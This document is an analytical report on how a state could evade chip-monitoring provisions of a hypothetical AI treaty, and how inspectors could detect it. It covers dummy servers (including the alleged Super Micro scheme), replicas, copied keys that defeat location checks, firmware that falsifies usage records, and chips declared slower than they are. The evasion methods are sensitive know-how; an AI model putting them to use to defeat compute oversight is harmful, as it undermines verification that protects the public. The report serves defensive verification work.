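# Counterfeit and Covertly Modified AI Chips Under an International Treaty: How Substitution Could Work and How Inspectors Could Detect It

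## What an AI agreement would need from declared chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would declare their accelerators, open them to monitoring and accept limits on their use. Such an agreement depends on the declared chips being what the state says they are. A state could declare counterfeit chips and use the real ones for forbidden work elsewhere, or declare real chips with hidden alterations that make forbidden work look permitted.

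The technical literature borrows two terms from computer security. The "prover" is the state whose chips are being inspected, and the "verifier" is the inspecting party, which may be another government or an international body. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would put each state in both roles at once.

No agreement of this kind is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the international proposals in April 2026, when they were still conceptual or in early negotiation. The United States and China have since made two narrower commitments. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, their presidents agreed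 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As reported, neither commitment limits chips or admits inspectors.

### Why the proposals govern chips

Training a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs many of them. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put the typical number for a frontier system at more than 100,000 H100s. Rules on such chips would leave most of the electronics industry unaffected, since high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

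The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. To enforce this, member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. No one could keep a cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

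The draft can tolerate small clusters because they train slowly. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, a thousand H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, which is why their draft restricts research as well as hardware. They concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

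Few companies can make these chips, so an agreement could start counting them at those companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier accelerators need. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The paper also compares eight proposals for AI agreements. By its tally, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and four rely on verification functions inside the chips.

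A registry is a bigger demand when the inspected state's own industry designs and makes the chips than when they come from a foreign supplier that keeps its own sales records. China is working towards making its own chips. AsiaOne reported that Bessent attributed China's weak demand for Nvidia's H200 to that effort, though he thought the country was probably many years behind.

### The parts of an accelerator

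The logic die, a piece of silicon at the centre of an accelerator, carries the circuits for calculation. The H100's die holds about 80 billion transistors, connected by layers of fine metal wiring. The smallest features are a few nanometres to tens of nanometres across, too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the model's numbers and supply them fast enough to keep the die busy. The die and memory are sealed together in a package with electrical contacts on the underside. An inspector who opens a server can see the packages and cooling plates but not the circuits inside.

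The package sits on a board with its power regulators and the connectors that link it to other accelerators. A server holds several such boards, and a data center holds racks of servers joined by fast networks. The links matter because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results.

An accelerator also contains firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip and controls its basic operation. The manufacturer usually writes the first part of this code into the silicon, in a read-only memory called the boot ROM, which no later update can change. The firmware relies on a security block, a region of the die that stores secret keys and performs cryptography. Security engineers prefer a block that does nothing else, because a simpler circuit is easier to defend. Nvidia's accelerators instead have a "GPU System Processor" with broader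 functions, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### From design to data center

Engineers first use a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits, to describe what the chip should do. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists every component and connection, and then into a layout, the exact geometry of each layer. One company may design the chip and another make it in a factory, or fab. Nvidia, for example, sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms).

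The foundry prints the layout onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. Technicians test the dies on the wafer, cut them apart and discard or downgrade the faulty ones. A packaging plant then joins each good die to memory from a different manufacturer and tests the finished package. Other firms mount the packages on boards, build the servers and install them in the data center, where the operator loads the remaining software.

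Inspectors can count chips at each handover, but someone can also alter them there. A designer can add a circuit to the chip's description, a fab can alter the layout, a packaging plant can put a different die under the lid, and an operator can swap boards. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. Enrolment happens somewhere along that path. It is the first recording of a chip's key or physical fingerprint, and inspectors compare all later readings against it. If someone alters a chip before enrolment, it enters the register in its altered state.

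### The functions that proposals rely on

Inspectors could do a lot with only access to buildings, by counting chips and installing cameras. Many proposals also include governance functions, which are chip features that report on the chip's use or constrain it. These functions mostly rely on digital signatures. A device signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine.

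**Secure boot** restricts the chip to approved system software. Code in the boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the piece after it, and so on until the operating system loads. Since system software can constrain everything the chip does later, an agreement could require software that keeps records or blocks certain work. In commercial products, the hardware vendor decides which software is approved. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might give the inspecting party this authority by revoking the vendor's keys. They also require that disabling secure boot always leave a trace, but many current products have an option to turn it off.

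**Attestation** is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs. As the chip starts, it computes a short digest, called a hash, of each piece of firmware and signs the hashes with its private key. Inspectors compare them with the hashes of the approved firmware, which would differ if even one character had been changed. Attestation is already part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that lets several parties run an agreed program on shared data without exposing the data to one another. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried such tools in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Whether inspectors can trust the signature depends on who put the key in the chip and who else has a copy.

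**Signed usage records** would show what a chip has been doing. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which chips sign certificates that tie a trained model to the code and data that produced it, or an output to the model that generated it. The records must be complete as well as authentic, because a state could otherwise withhold the certificates for a forbidden run. A simpler record would count operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, since Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks over the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari found no working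 prototype of on-chip metering in the literature he reviewed, and he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

**Location reports** would show that a chip has stayed where the state declared it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method based on response times. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within two milliseconds comes from a device at most 300 kilometres away. Network delays can make the device seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method's main weakness is that it locates whatever device holds the chip's private key, so a state that extracted the key could answer from the declared site while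 the chip worked somewhere else.

These functions are at different stages of readiness, and Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. Their optimism, like that of Baker and colleagues, rests partly on equipment that monitors the chips from outside, so that the chips themselves have to do less.

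### When the designer works for the other side

Commercial chip security relies on a party the customer trusts. A company that rents cloud accelerators may suspect the cloud operator, but it trusts Nvidia to have designed a chip the operator cannot subvert. A chip designer may suspect a foreign foundry, but it knows its own design and can compare the finished product with it. US export controls also rely on a trusted party. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that could be in place within about a year, and the government making these checks can ask an American designer for help.

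Under a treaty between rivals, inspectors may not be able to trust the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort in which hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the inspecting party. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats that experts in their field usually plan for. Much of the published research on hardware security assumes an untrusted manufacturer and an honest designer, and several of its methods don't work if the designer is dishonest. Inspectors might confirm that a chip matches its layout in every detail and still miss a hidden circuit, because the circuit was in the design from the beginning. The designer would also supply the reference values for attestation and the chip's stated performance, and would normally hold the keys that approve new firmware.

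Vulnerabilities in commercial products give a rough sense of the difficulty. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security hardware, even though both companies wanted the hardware to be secure. An inspected state that controls a chip's design can add a vulnerability deliberately and keep it secret.

Chinese inspectors in an American data center would have as much reason for suspicion as American inspectors examining an Ascend chip, because American companies design the chips and run the servers there.

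A treaty would give inspectors rights that no ordinary customer has. They could visit sites, seal rooms, install cameras and take chips away to dismantle them. Ansari therefore argues against requiring tamper-proof chips. He would accept chips on which tampering leaves evidence, the standard he attributes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

Inspectors need to find out whether a declared chip is the same unit that was registered at enrolment, and whether it behaves as declared. Behaving as declared includes recording its usage accurately, running only approved firmware and having the computing power stated in its papers. Inspectors need to check both because the registered unit can contain a circuit that falsifies its usage records, and a chip of the same model that behaves as declared can use a copied key to stand in for one that has been removed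 from the building.

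## The forms of substitution and what each gains the cheat

Substitution can take five main forms. A state can put a dummy, which looks like a chip or server but doesn't work, in the declared rack and use the real chip elsewhere. It can do the same with a replica, a working chip that passes for a different model or unit. It can copy one chip's secret key or serial number to another, so two chips appear in the register as one. It can leave a declared chip in place but alter it so that its governance functions give false reports. A state that designs its own chips can declare them to be slower than they are.

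Dummies, replicas and copied identities let the state run real chips where inspectors won't find them, usually at a secret site with its own power and cooling. Altered chips and understated performance free up computation on chips that inspectors can see.

| Form | What the state gains | Secret site needed? | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | The real chip's whole output | Yes | Switch it on and run a computation that inspectors choose |
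| Working replica | The real chip's output, less what the replica could have done in secret | Yes | Time a demanding computation at full load |
| Copied identity | One uncounted chip per copy | Usually | Count the chips by hand and challenge them all at once |
| Altered chip | As much working time as false records can cover | No | Compare its records with its power use, and rerun some of the recorded work |
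| Understated performance | The gap between true and declared speed | No | Measure the die and compare it with chips of known speed |

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Dummies take the least technical skill, and prosecutors in a New York criminal case allege that they were used on a large scale. The case concerns US export controls, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The prosecutors' account appears in the indictment and in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and much of it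 is still unproven.

Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. The real number was probably lower, because the price of a server includes other parts and some of the servers held newer chips.

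CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that, according to the indictment, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer by the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2024, which ended in June 2024. Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. Chang allegedly responded by managing the auditors' access and arranging for a "friendly" auditor. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Chang also helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

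The group allegedly set out thousands of non-working copies of the servers for the inspections. Fortune (2026) reported that the group organised an on-site team to stage them. Dummies stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. According to Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, prosecutors also allege that one auditor was off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the staged servers.

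In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce came to check on the servers. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to the indictment. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim in its release that it worked.

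Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose board reported in August that it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Despite Sun's plea, the detailed account of the dummies still comes from the indictment and has not been tested at trial.

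### What the inspections apparently left out

The group allegedly used the same dummies in August and again in December, which suggests that they passed the first audit. If so, the auditors probably never switched them on, because a non-working server would have failed immediately. The servers were supposedly in storage, so nobody would have expected to see them running. A serial number on a sticker does not verify the server it is attached to, and reviewing photographs supplied by the company under audit is not an inspection.

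Auditors could also have asked why a company would leave billions of dollars' worth of AI servers in boxes, or where it had the electricity to run them. The false leases may have been meant to answer such questions.

Treaty inspectors could insist that declared chips be installed and powered, or bring equipment to test the ones in storage. They would need precautions that the Super Micro auditors did not, because a state can prepare a dummy more thoroughly than a smuggler can. A dummy containing a small computer and a network connection could send the inspectors' test problem to a real chip in another building and relay the answer. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the servers from outside networks. They should also test many chips at once, so that one real chip can't answer for several dummies.

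Even a good test shows only which chips were present during the inspection. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* mentions an accusation, reported by the website Tom's Hardware, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia, passed audits there and then sent the chips elsewhere. If that happened, the auditors saw real hardware, and switching it on would not have revealed where it was going. Inspectors would need seals, cameras or repeat visits to detect such a move.

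A supplier can sometimes impose a penalty that inspectors can't. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Nvidia's response to the charges, in which the company said it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Losing that support wouldn't deter a state that makes and maintains its own accelerators.

### Working replicas

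When switched on, a replica reports the right model name, runs the usual software and gives correct answers. Even if a state could make one, swapping it for a declared chip might not be worth the trouble. If the replica were as good as the declared chip, the state could get the same result with less risk by leaving the declared chip in place and running the replica at the secret site.

The swap therefore benefits the cheat only when the replica is worse than the chip it replaces. For example, a state might repackage its older accelerators to look like its newest model. If an old chip has 30 percent of a new one's speed, each swap gives the secret site a new chip instead of an old one, a gain of 70 percent of a new chip's speed.

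Inspectors can detect a slow replica with a speed test. They give the chip a calculation large enough to occupy all its arithmetic units and fill its memory, using fresh random numbers so that the chip can't return a stored answer. A chip running at 30 percent of the declared speed takes more than three times as long as it should. Neighbouring chips in the rack could do part of the work, so inspectors would need to load them at the same time. The test should also cover the links between chips, since a replica that does arithmetic quickly but exchanges results slowly could be nearly useless for training.

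A replica that passes all of this at full speed could still deceive inspectors about which unit they were looking at, but it would free very little computing power compared with hiding the replica.

### Copied identities

A register that recognises chips by their signatures will accept any device that holds the right key. Suppose a state makes 101,000 chips, gives 1,000 of them copies of other chips' keys, and enrols the other 100,000. If inspectors rely on signatures alone, they will count 100,000 identities and miss the 1,000 extra chips.

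A copied key helps the cheat only when something checks a chip's identity. A chip that sits at a secret site and never has to identify itself is ordinary undeclared compute, and a copy adds nothing there. But if, for example, accelerators stop working without a periodic licence from the inspecting party, a copied key could let one licence keep two chips running. A copy can also hide a chip's removal, if a device at the declared site uses it to answer location checks for the missing chip. If inspectors never count the packages by hand, the state might not need a secret site, because the extra chips could sit in the declared hall.

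Inspectors can detect the simplest versions by counting every package and challenging all the chips at the same moment. More packages than identities, or two answers under one identity, would expose the copying. The state's best defence is to stop one of the two chips that share an identity from responding. Inspectors then have to check whether the chip they are examining is the one they enrolled, using a physical property that isn't copied with the key. If it is the enrolled chip, there is nothing wrong to find at the declared site, and inspectors can find the other chip only by locating the building that houses it.

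### Altered chips

An altered chip can pass every test described so far because it was in the rack at enrolment, has its own key, and runs at its declared speed. But a hidden circuit or a change to its firmware makes its reports false. The chip might leave some operations out of its usage record, or attest to approved firmware while running something else.

A state that covertly modifies its declared chips gains computing time on hardware that it already operates openly. The declared hall already has the power, cooling and fast network that a large training run needs, which a secret site would have to duplicate. A change to the chip's design also reaches every unit that the fab makes from it, whereas someone has to build, label and place each dummy.

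Inspectors can, however, measure the electricity that computation uses without relying on the chip's own records. If those records show idle chips while the hall draws full power, something is wrong. A careful state would therefore hide forbidden work behind permitted work that it really did. Training runs commonly achieve about 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. Suppose a state achieves 40 percent but reports 30. It finishes the declared work in three quarters of the reported time and can use the remaining quarter for forbidden work, with the power draw looking much the same throughout.

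Inspectors could catch this by rerunning part of the declared work on similar chips and comparing the time it takes with the hours declared. A discrepancy of a quarter of the hours would be hard to explain away, but one or two percent might be indistinguishable from the time an ordinary data center loses to restarts, faults and delays.

### Chips that are faster than their papers

A state could understate a chip's performance in its registration papers without faking the chip's identity or tampering with it after enrolment. The chip may even report its activity accurately. This would be hard with an Nvidia accelerator, because customers all over the world have measured its performance. If a state designs a chip itself and sells it to nobody abroad, inspectors may have little evidence of its performance beyond the state's own data sheet.

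That number matters because an agreement has to convert different chips into a common unit. If a domestic chip is as fast as an H100 but its papers list half that speed, an unmonitored cluster of 32 would appear to meet the 16-H100 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The state could run such clusters openly. Inspectors would also underestimate the computation in training runs if they multiplied the number of chips by the hours and the declared speed. A run they estimated at 10^22 operations, the draft's threshold for approval, would have used twice as many.

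A cheat can make a fast chip look slow in several ways. Firmware can limit the chip's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, and lift the limit later. The designer can also leave working parts of the die switched off at enrolment. Switching parts off also has a legitimate use, because it lets manufacturers sell dies with small defects. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, and the fastest version on sale uses 132. The cheat can also omit a number format from the chip's documentation. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the H100's peak speed, and developers can do some AI work at the lower precision.

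A speed test can expose dummies and slow replicas, because no chip can run faster than its circuits allow. But any chip can run slower, so the test gives only a lower limit on a chip's top speed. To find the upper limit, which is what they need here, inspectors have to estimate it from the area of the die, the fineness of its features, the number of arithmetic units, the memory beside it and the power that the board can supply. If a die were as large as an H100's and had equally fine features, but its declared speed were a third of the H100's, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation.

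The state could reply that its engineers had produced a poor design, which might be true. Negotiators could avoid the argument by rating each chip at what its hardware could plausibly achieve, regardless of its documented performance. But an honest state with inefficient chips would then use up its allowance faster than its real computing power justified.

### A comparison of the compute freed

The table compares how quickly each method would let a state that declares 100,000 chips reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Each chip is equal to one H100 and runs at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier.

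| Method | H100-equivalents available for forbidden work | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dummies | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000 replicas | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000 copied identities | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 altered chips, 1 percent of their time | 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 altered chips, 10 percent of their time | 10,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 altered chips, all of their time | 100,000 | 7 hours |
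| 100,000 chips, each 20 percent faster than declared | 20,000 | 35 hours |

The three diversions have different drawbacks for the state. With dummies, the declared site loses 1 percent of its output. With replicas that run at 30 percent speed, it loses 0.7 percent, but the state can't also use the replicas in secret, so its net gain is 700 H100-equivalents. Copying identities doesn't reduce the declared site's output, but the state has to manufacture 1,000 extra chips without the inspectors noticing. In each case the secret site would draw about a megawatt.

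If the state used all three methods, it would have 3,000 chips for forbidden work. Altering the whole declared stock would yield more computing power than that if the forbidden work took more than 3 percent of the chips' time. The state could not use all of their time, because then none of the declared work would get done, and inspectors who asked for any of its results would find out.

How much these differences matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. If the limit is 10^24 operations, diverting 1,000 chips is a serious violation, because they could complete about 12 runs of that size a year. If the agreement covered only frontier training runs, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s, the same chips would be about 1 percent of those needed. A state using dummies to reach that scale would have to replace the chips in nearly all its declared racks, and inspectors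 would notice when they switched on a handful of servers. Altered or understated chips could contribute tens of thousands of H100-equivalents while every rack remained full of working chips.

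## Whether a state with its own fabs could build a convincing replica

A state could label one of its own accelerators as a foreign model, such as a Chinese-made chip presented as an Nvidia H100. It could also secretly alter a domestic model and present it as the standard version, such as modified Ascends placed among ordinary ones. Chinese fabs could not make a convincing H100 today, but altering an Ascend would take little more work than making any new version of a chip.

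### Altering a domestic chip

Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them. If the Chinese government directed both companies, it would have the design files, the masks (plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip), the firmware and the keys that sign it, all of which a forger normally lacks. Engineers would edit the design, order new masks for the changed layers and run wafers through the usual machines. The altered chip would have the same case, memory and fine structure as a standard one, nearly the same speed and power draw, and firmware with a valid signature. If the engineers changed only the firmware, they would not need to make new chips.

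Genuine chips of the same model can differ, which would help the state explain away some differences in a replica. TechNode (2025) reported that SMIC was mass-producing the Ascend 910C, but other units of that model contain dies made by TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found Samsung memory in some units of one variant and memory from the Chinese company CXMT in others. If inspectors found that two Ascends differed inside, the state could say it had changed suppliers. Inspectors could ask the state to declare every version at enrolment, and could compare older models with chips bought before the agreement existed. For models released later, they would have only the chips the state gave them.

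### Making a chip pass as Nvidia's

A state that wanted to replace an H100 in a declared rack with its own chip could easily match the case and markings. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly changed labels with a hair dryer, and a packaging plant could reproduce the dimensions, contacts and engraved text without an advanced fab.

The firmware's responses are harder to imitate. A replica can store the model name and serial number and return them when the server queries it. But inspectors would also run programs in Nvidia's machine instructions, and the replica would have to carry out each instruction correctly even though Nvidia does not fully document them. This is a design problem, so an older manufacturing process would not make it harder.

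By the end of the 1970s, Soviet factories were making a version of the Intel 8080, a processor released in 1974. It carried out the same instructions, so it could run programs written for the 8080, and Soviet fabs could by then print features about as fine as Intel's had been. The 40-pin version also had the same pin layout, but its pins were 2.5 millimetres apart because Soviet industry used metric spacing, while Intel's were a tenth of an inch, or 2.54 millimetres, apart. Over the 20 pins on each side, the difference added up to about three quarters of a millimetre, enough to detect with a ruler. The makers wanted compatibility and did not try to disguise the chip, which they sold under a Soviet part number. The 8080 also had only about 5,000 transistors, few enough for engineers to trace from photographs, while the H100 has some 16 million times as many.

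Inspectors can also compare the exact results of arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of the steps affects the last digits. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but subtracting first gives 1. An accelerator adds many products at once, and designs differ in how they order and round these sums. The state's engineers could work out Nvidia's rules by experiment and build them into the replica, again without a better fab. They could instead imitate the rules in software on an existing Ascend, but each operation would then take several steps and the chip would fail a speed test.

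Even the most advanced fab cannot manufacture the vendor's signed key, so the state would have to extract a key from a genuine chip or get one from Nvidia.

A replica's memory has to match the original's in both capacity and speed. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at about 3.35 terabytes per second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory but reads it at only 1.6 terabytes per second, probably because Huawei used a cheaper type than HBM, according to the research group Epoch AI. Huawei's 910C uses HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix and reaches 3.2 terabytes per second, so a state could come close to the H100's memory speed with foreign parts. Chinese-made HBM is about two generations behind the best, according to Epoch, and is very scarce.

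### Why an older process shows in size, speed or power

SMIC's most advanced mass-production process is N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5-nanometre-class process with a density of about 138 million, and it makes Nvidia's newest chips on a process that reaches 224 million.

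The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres. The same circuits would need about 1.2 times the area, or 990 square millimetres, at the density of SMIC's N+3 process. A lithography machine cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres. Some circuits, such as those that drive the external connections, hardly change size between processes, but even if half the die stayed the same size, the copy would need about 900. The state would have to split the design over two dies, and an X-ray of the package would show the extra die.

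A chip made on an older process also uses more power. The power a circuit uses in switching is roughly C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of the parts that switch, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. An older process has larger transistors and longer wires, which have more capacitance, and it usually needs a higher voltage to reach the same clock speed. Raising the voltage by 10 percent increases the power by 21 percent at the same clock speed.

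Designers can avoid some of this by using more silicon. Twice as many arithmetic units at half the clock speed do the same work, and the slower clock allows a lower voltage. A replica could then match the H100 in both speed and power, but it would need far more die area.

With Huawei's current technology, a chip as fast as an H100 would need four of the dies used in the Ascend 950. According to Epoch, the Ascend 950 has two N+3 dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which together nearly equal the H100's area. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is half as fast as the H100. Transistor density can explain only part of that gap, and the rest comes from the design, the clock speed and the power limit.

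Ahmad and Wagner's phone comparison suggests that the power penalty can be large. They found that one of Apple's small, low-power cores did 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core did on 4.5 watts. Part of the gap is due to Apple's better designs rather than manufacturing. For data center chips, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that analysts generally rate Nvidia's H200 above the Ascend series in performance per watt.

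Older foreign chips are easier to copy. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6 process, so a chip made on it should have room for the circuits of the A100, an accelerator Nvidia released in 2020 on TSMC's 7-nanometre technology. A state with better fabs than its rival could also match the speed and power of the rival's chips by running its own more slowly.

### What Chinese fabs can make in late 2026

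SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work, so outsiders rely on analysts' estimates. Morgan Stanley estimated a yield of 30 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2025 and expected 70 percent by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware reported a yield of about 20 percent for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC.

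Large dies have the lowest yields, because a single defect can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The 910B's die measures about 665 square millimetres, so a 30 percent yield implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 78 percent of Kirin-sized dies (140 square millimetres) would work, compared with 48 percent of dies the size of the Ascend 950's and 23 percent of dies the size of the H100's. The defect rate on N+3 may be higher, since the 910B uses an older and more mature process.

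TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 worked for phones but would yield too poorly for the much larger chips in data centers. Huawei went ahead with N+3 but used smaller dies. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends of all models in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next model, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Epoch expects the 960 series to use N+3 as well.

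Epoch considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's output. Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips would use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 would use the slower memory, and the rest would depend on foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. CXMT is expanding its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ. SemiAnalysis projected 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for processes of 7 nanometres and below. Sources told Nikkei that China's output of such chips was under 20,000 wafers a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, since fabs rarely run at full capacity and definitions of an advanced chip vary. Ahmad and Wagner add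 that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so inspectors would have to watch more than one company.

Even the lower figure is more than enough for a batch of replicas. To make 1,000 chips as fast as an H100, each with four 400-square-millimetre dies, SMIC would need 4,000 working dies. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies, of which roughly half would work, so SMIC would need about 60 wafers, which is less than a day's output.

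China's fabs could print finer and denser circuits if they had extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by Asia Times. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had still not produced any working chips.

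In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a separate prototype of an EUV light source, a critical part of an EUV machine. It produced 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production machines use several hundred. The company expects to commercialise it in three to five years. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide and suggests the late 2030s as a starting point for estimating when Chinese EUV machines will reach commercial scale.

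These longer forecasts concern mass production, and a forger needs far fewer chips. A machine that produced a few hundred good wafers a year would be a commercial failure, but it could make thousands of replicas. Inspectors worried about forged Nvidia chips should pay more attention to when a Chinese EUV machine first produces working chips than to when commercial production begins.

### How a die identifies its maker

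An electron microscope can show both which circuits a die contains and how its maker built it. Foundries choose their own spacing for wires and transistors, which engineers can measure in a cross-section. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030, which SMIC made on its N+3 process, with a MediaTek phone chip that TSMC made on its N6 process. The two processes differ in density by only about 5 percent, but several of their dimensions differ clearly.

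| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
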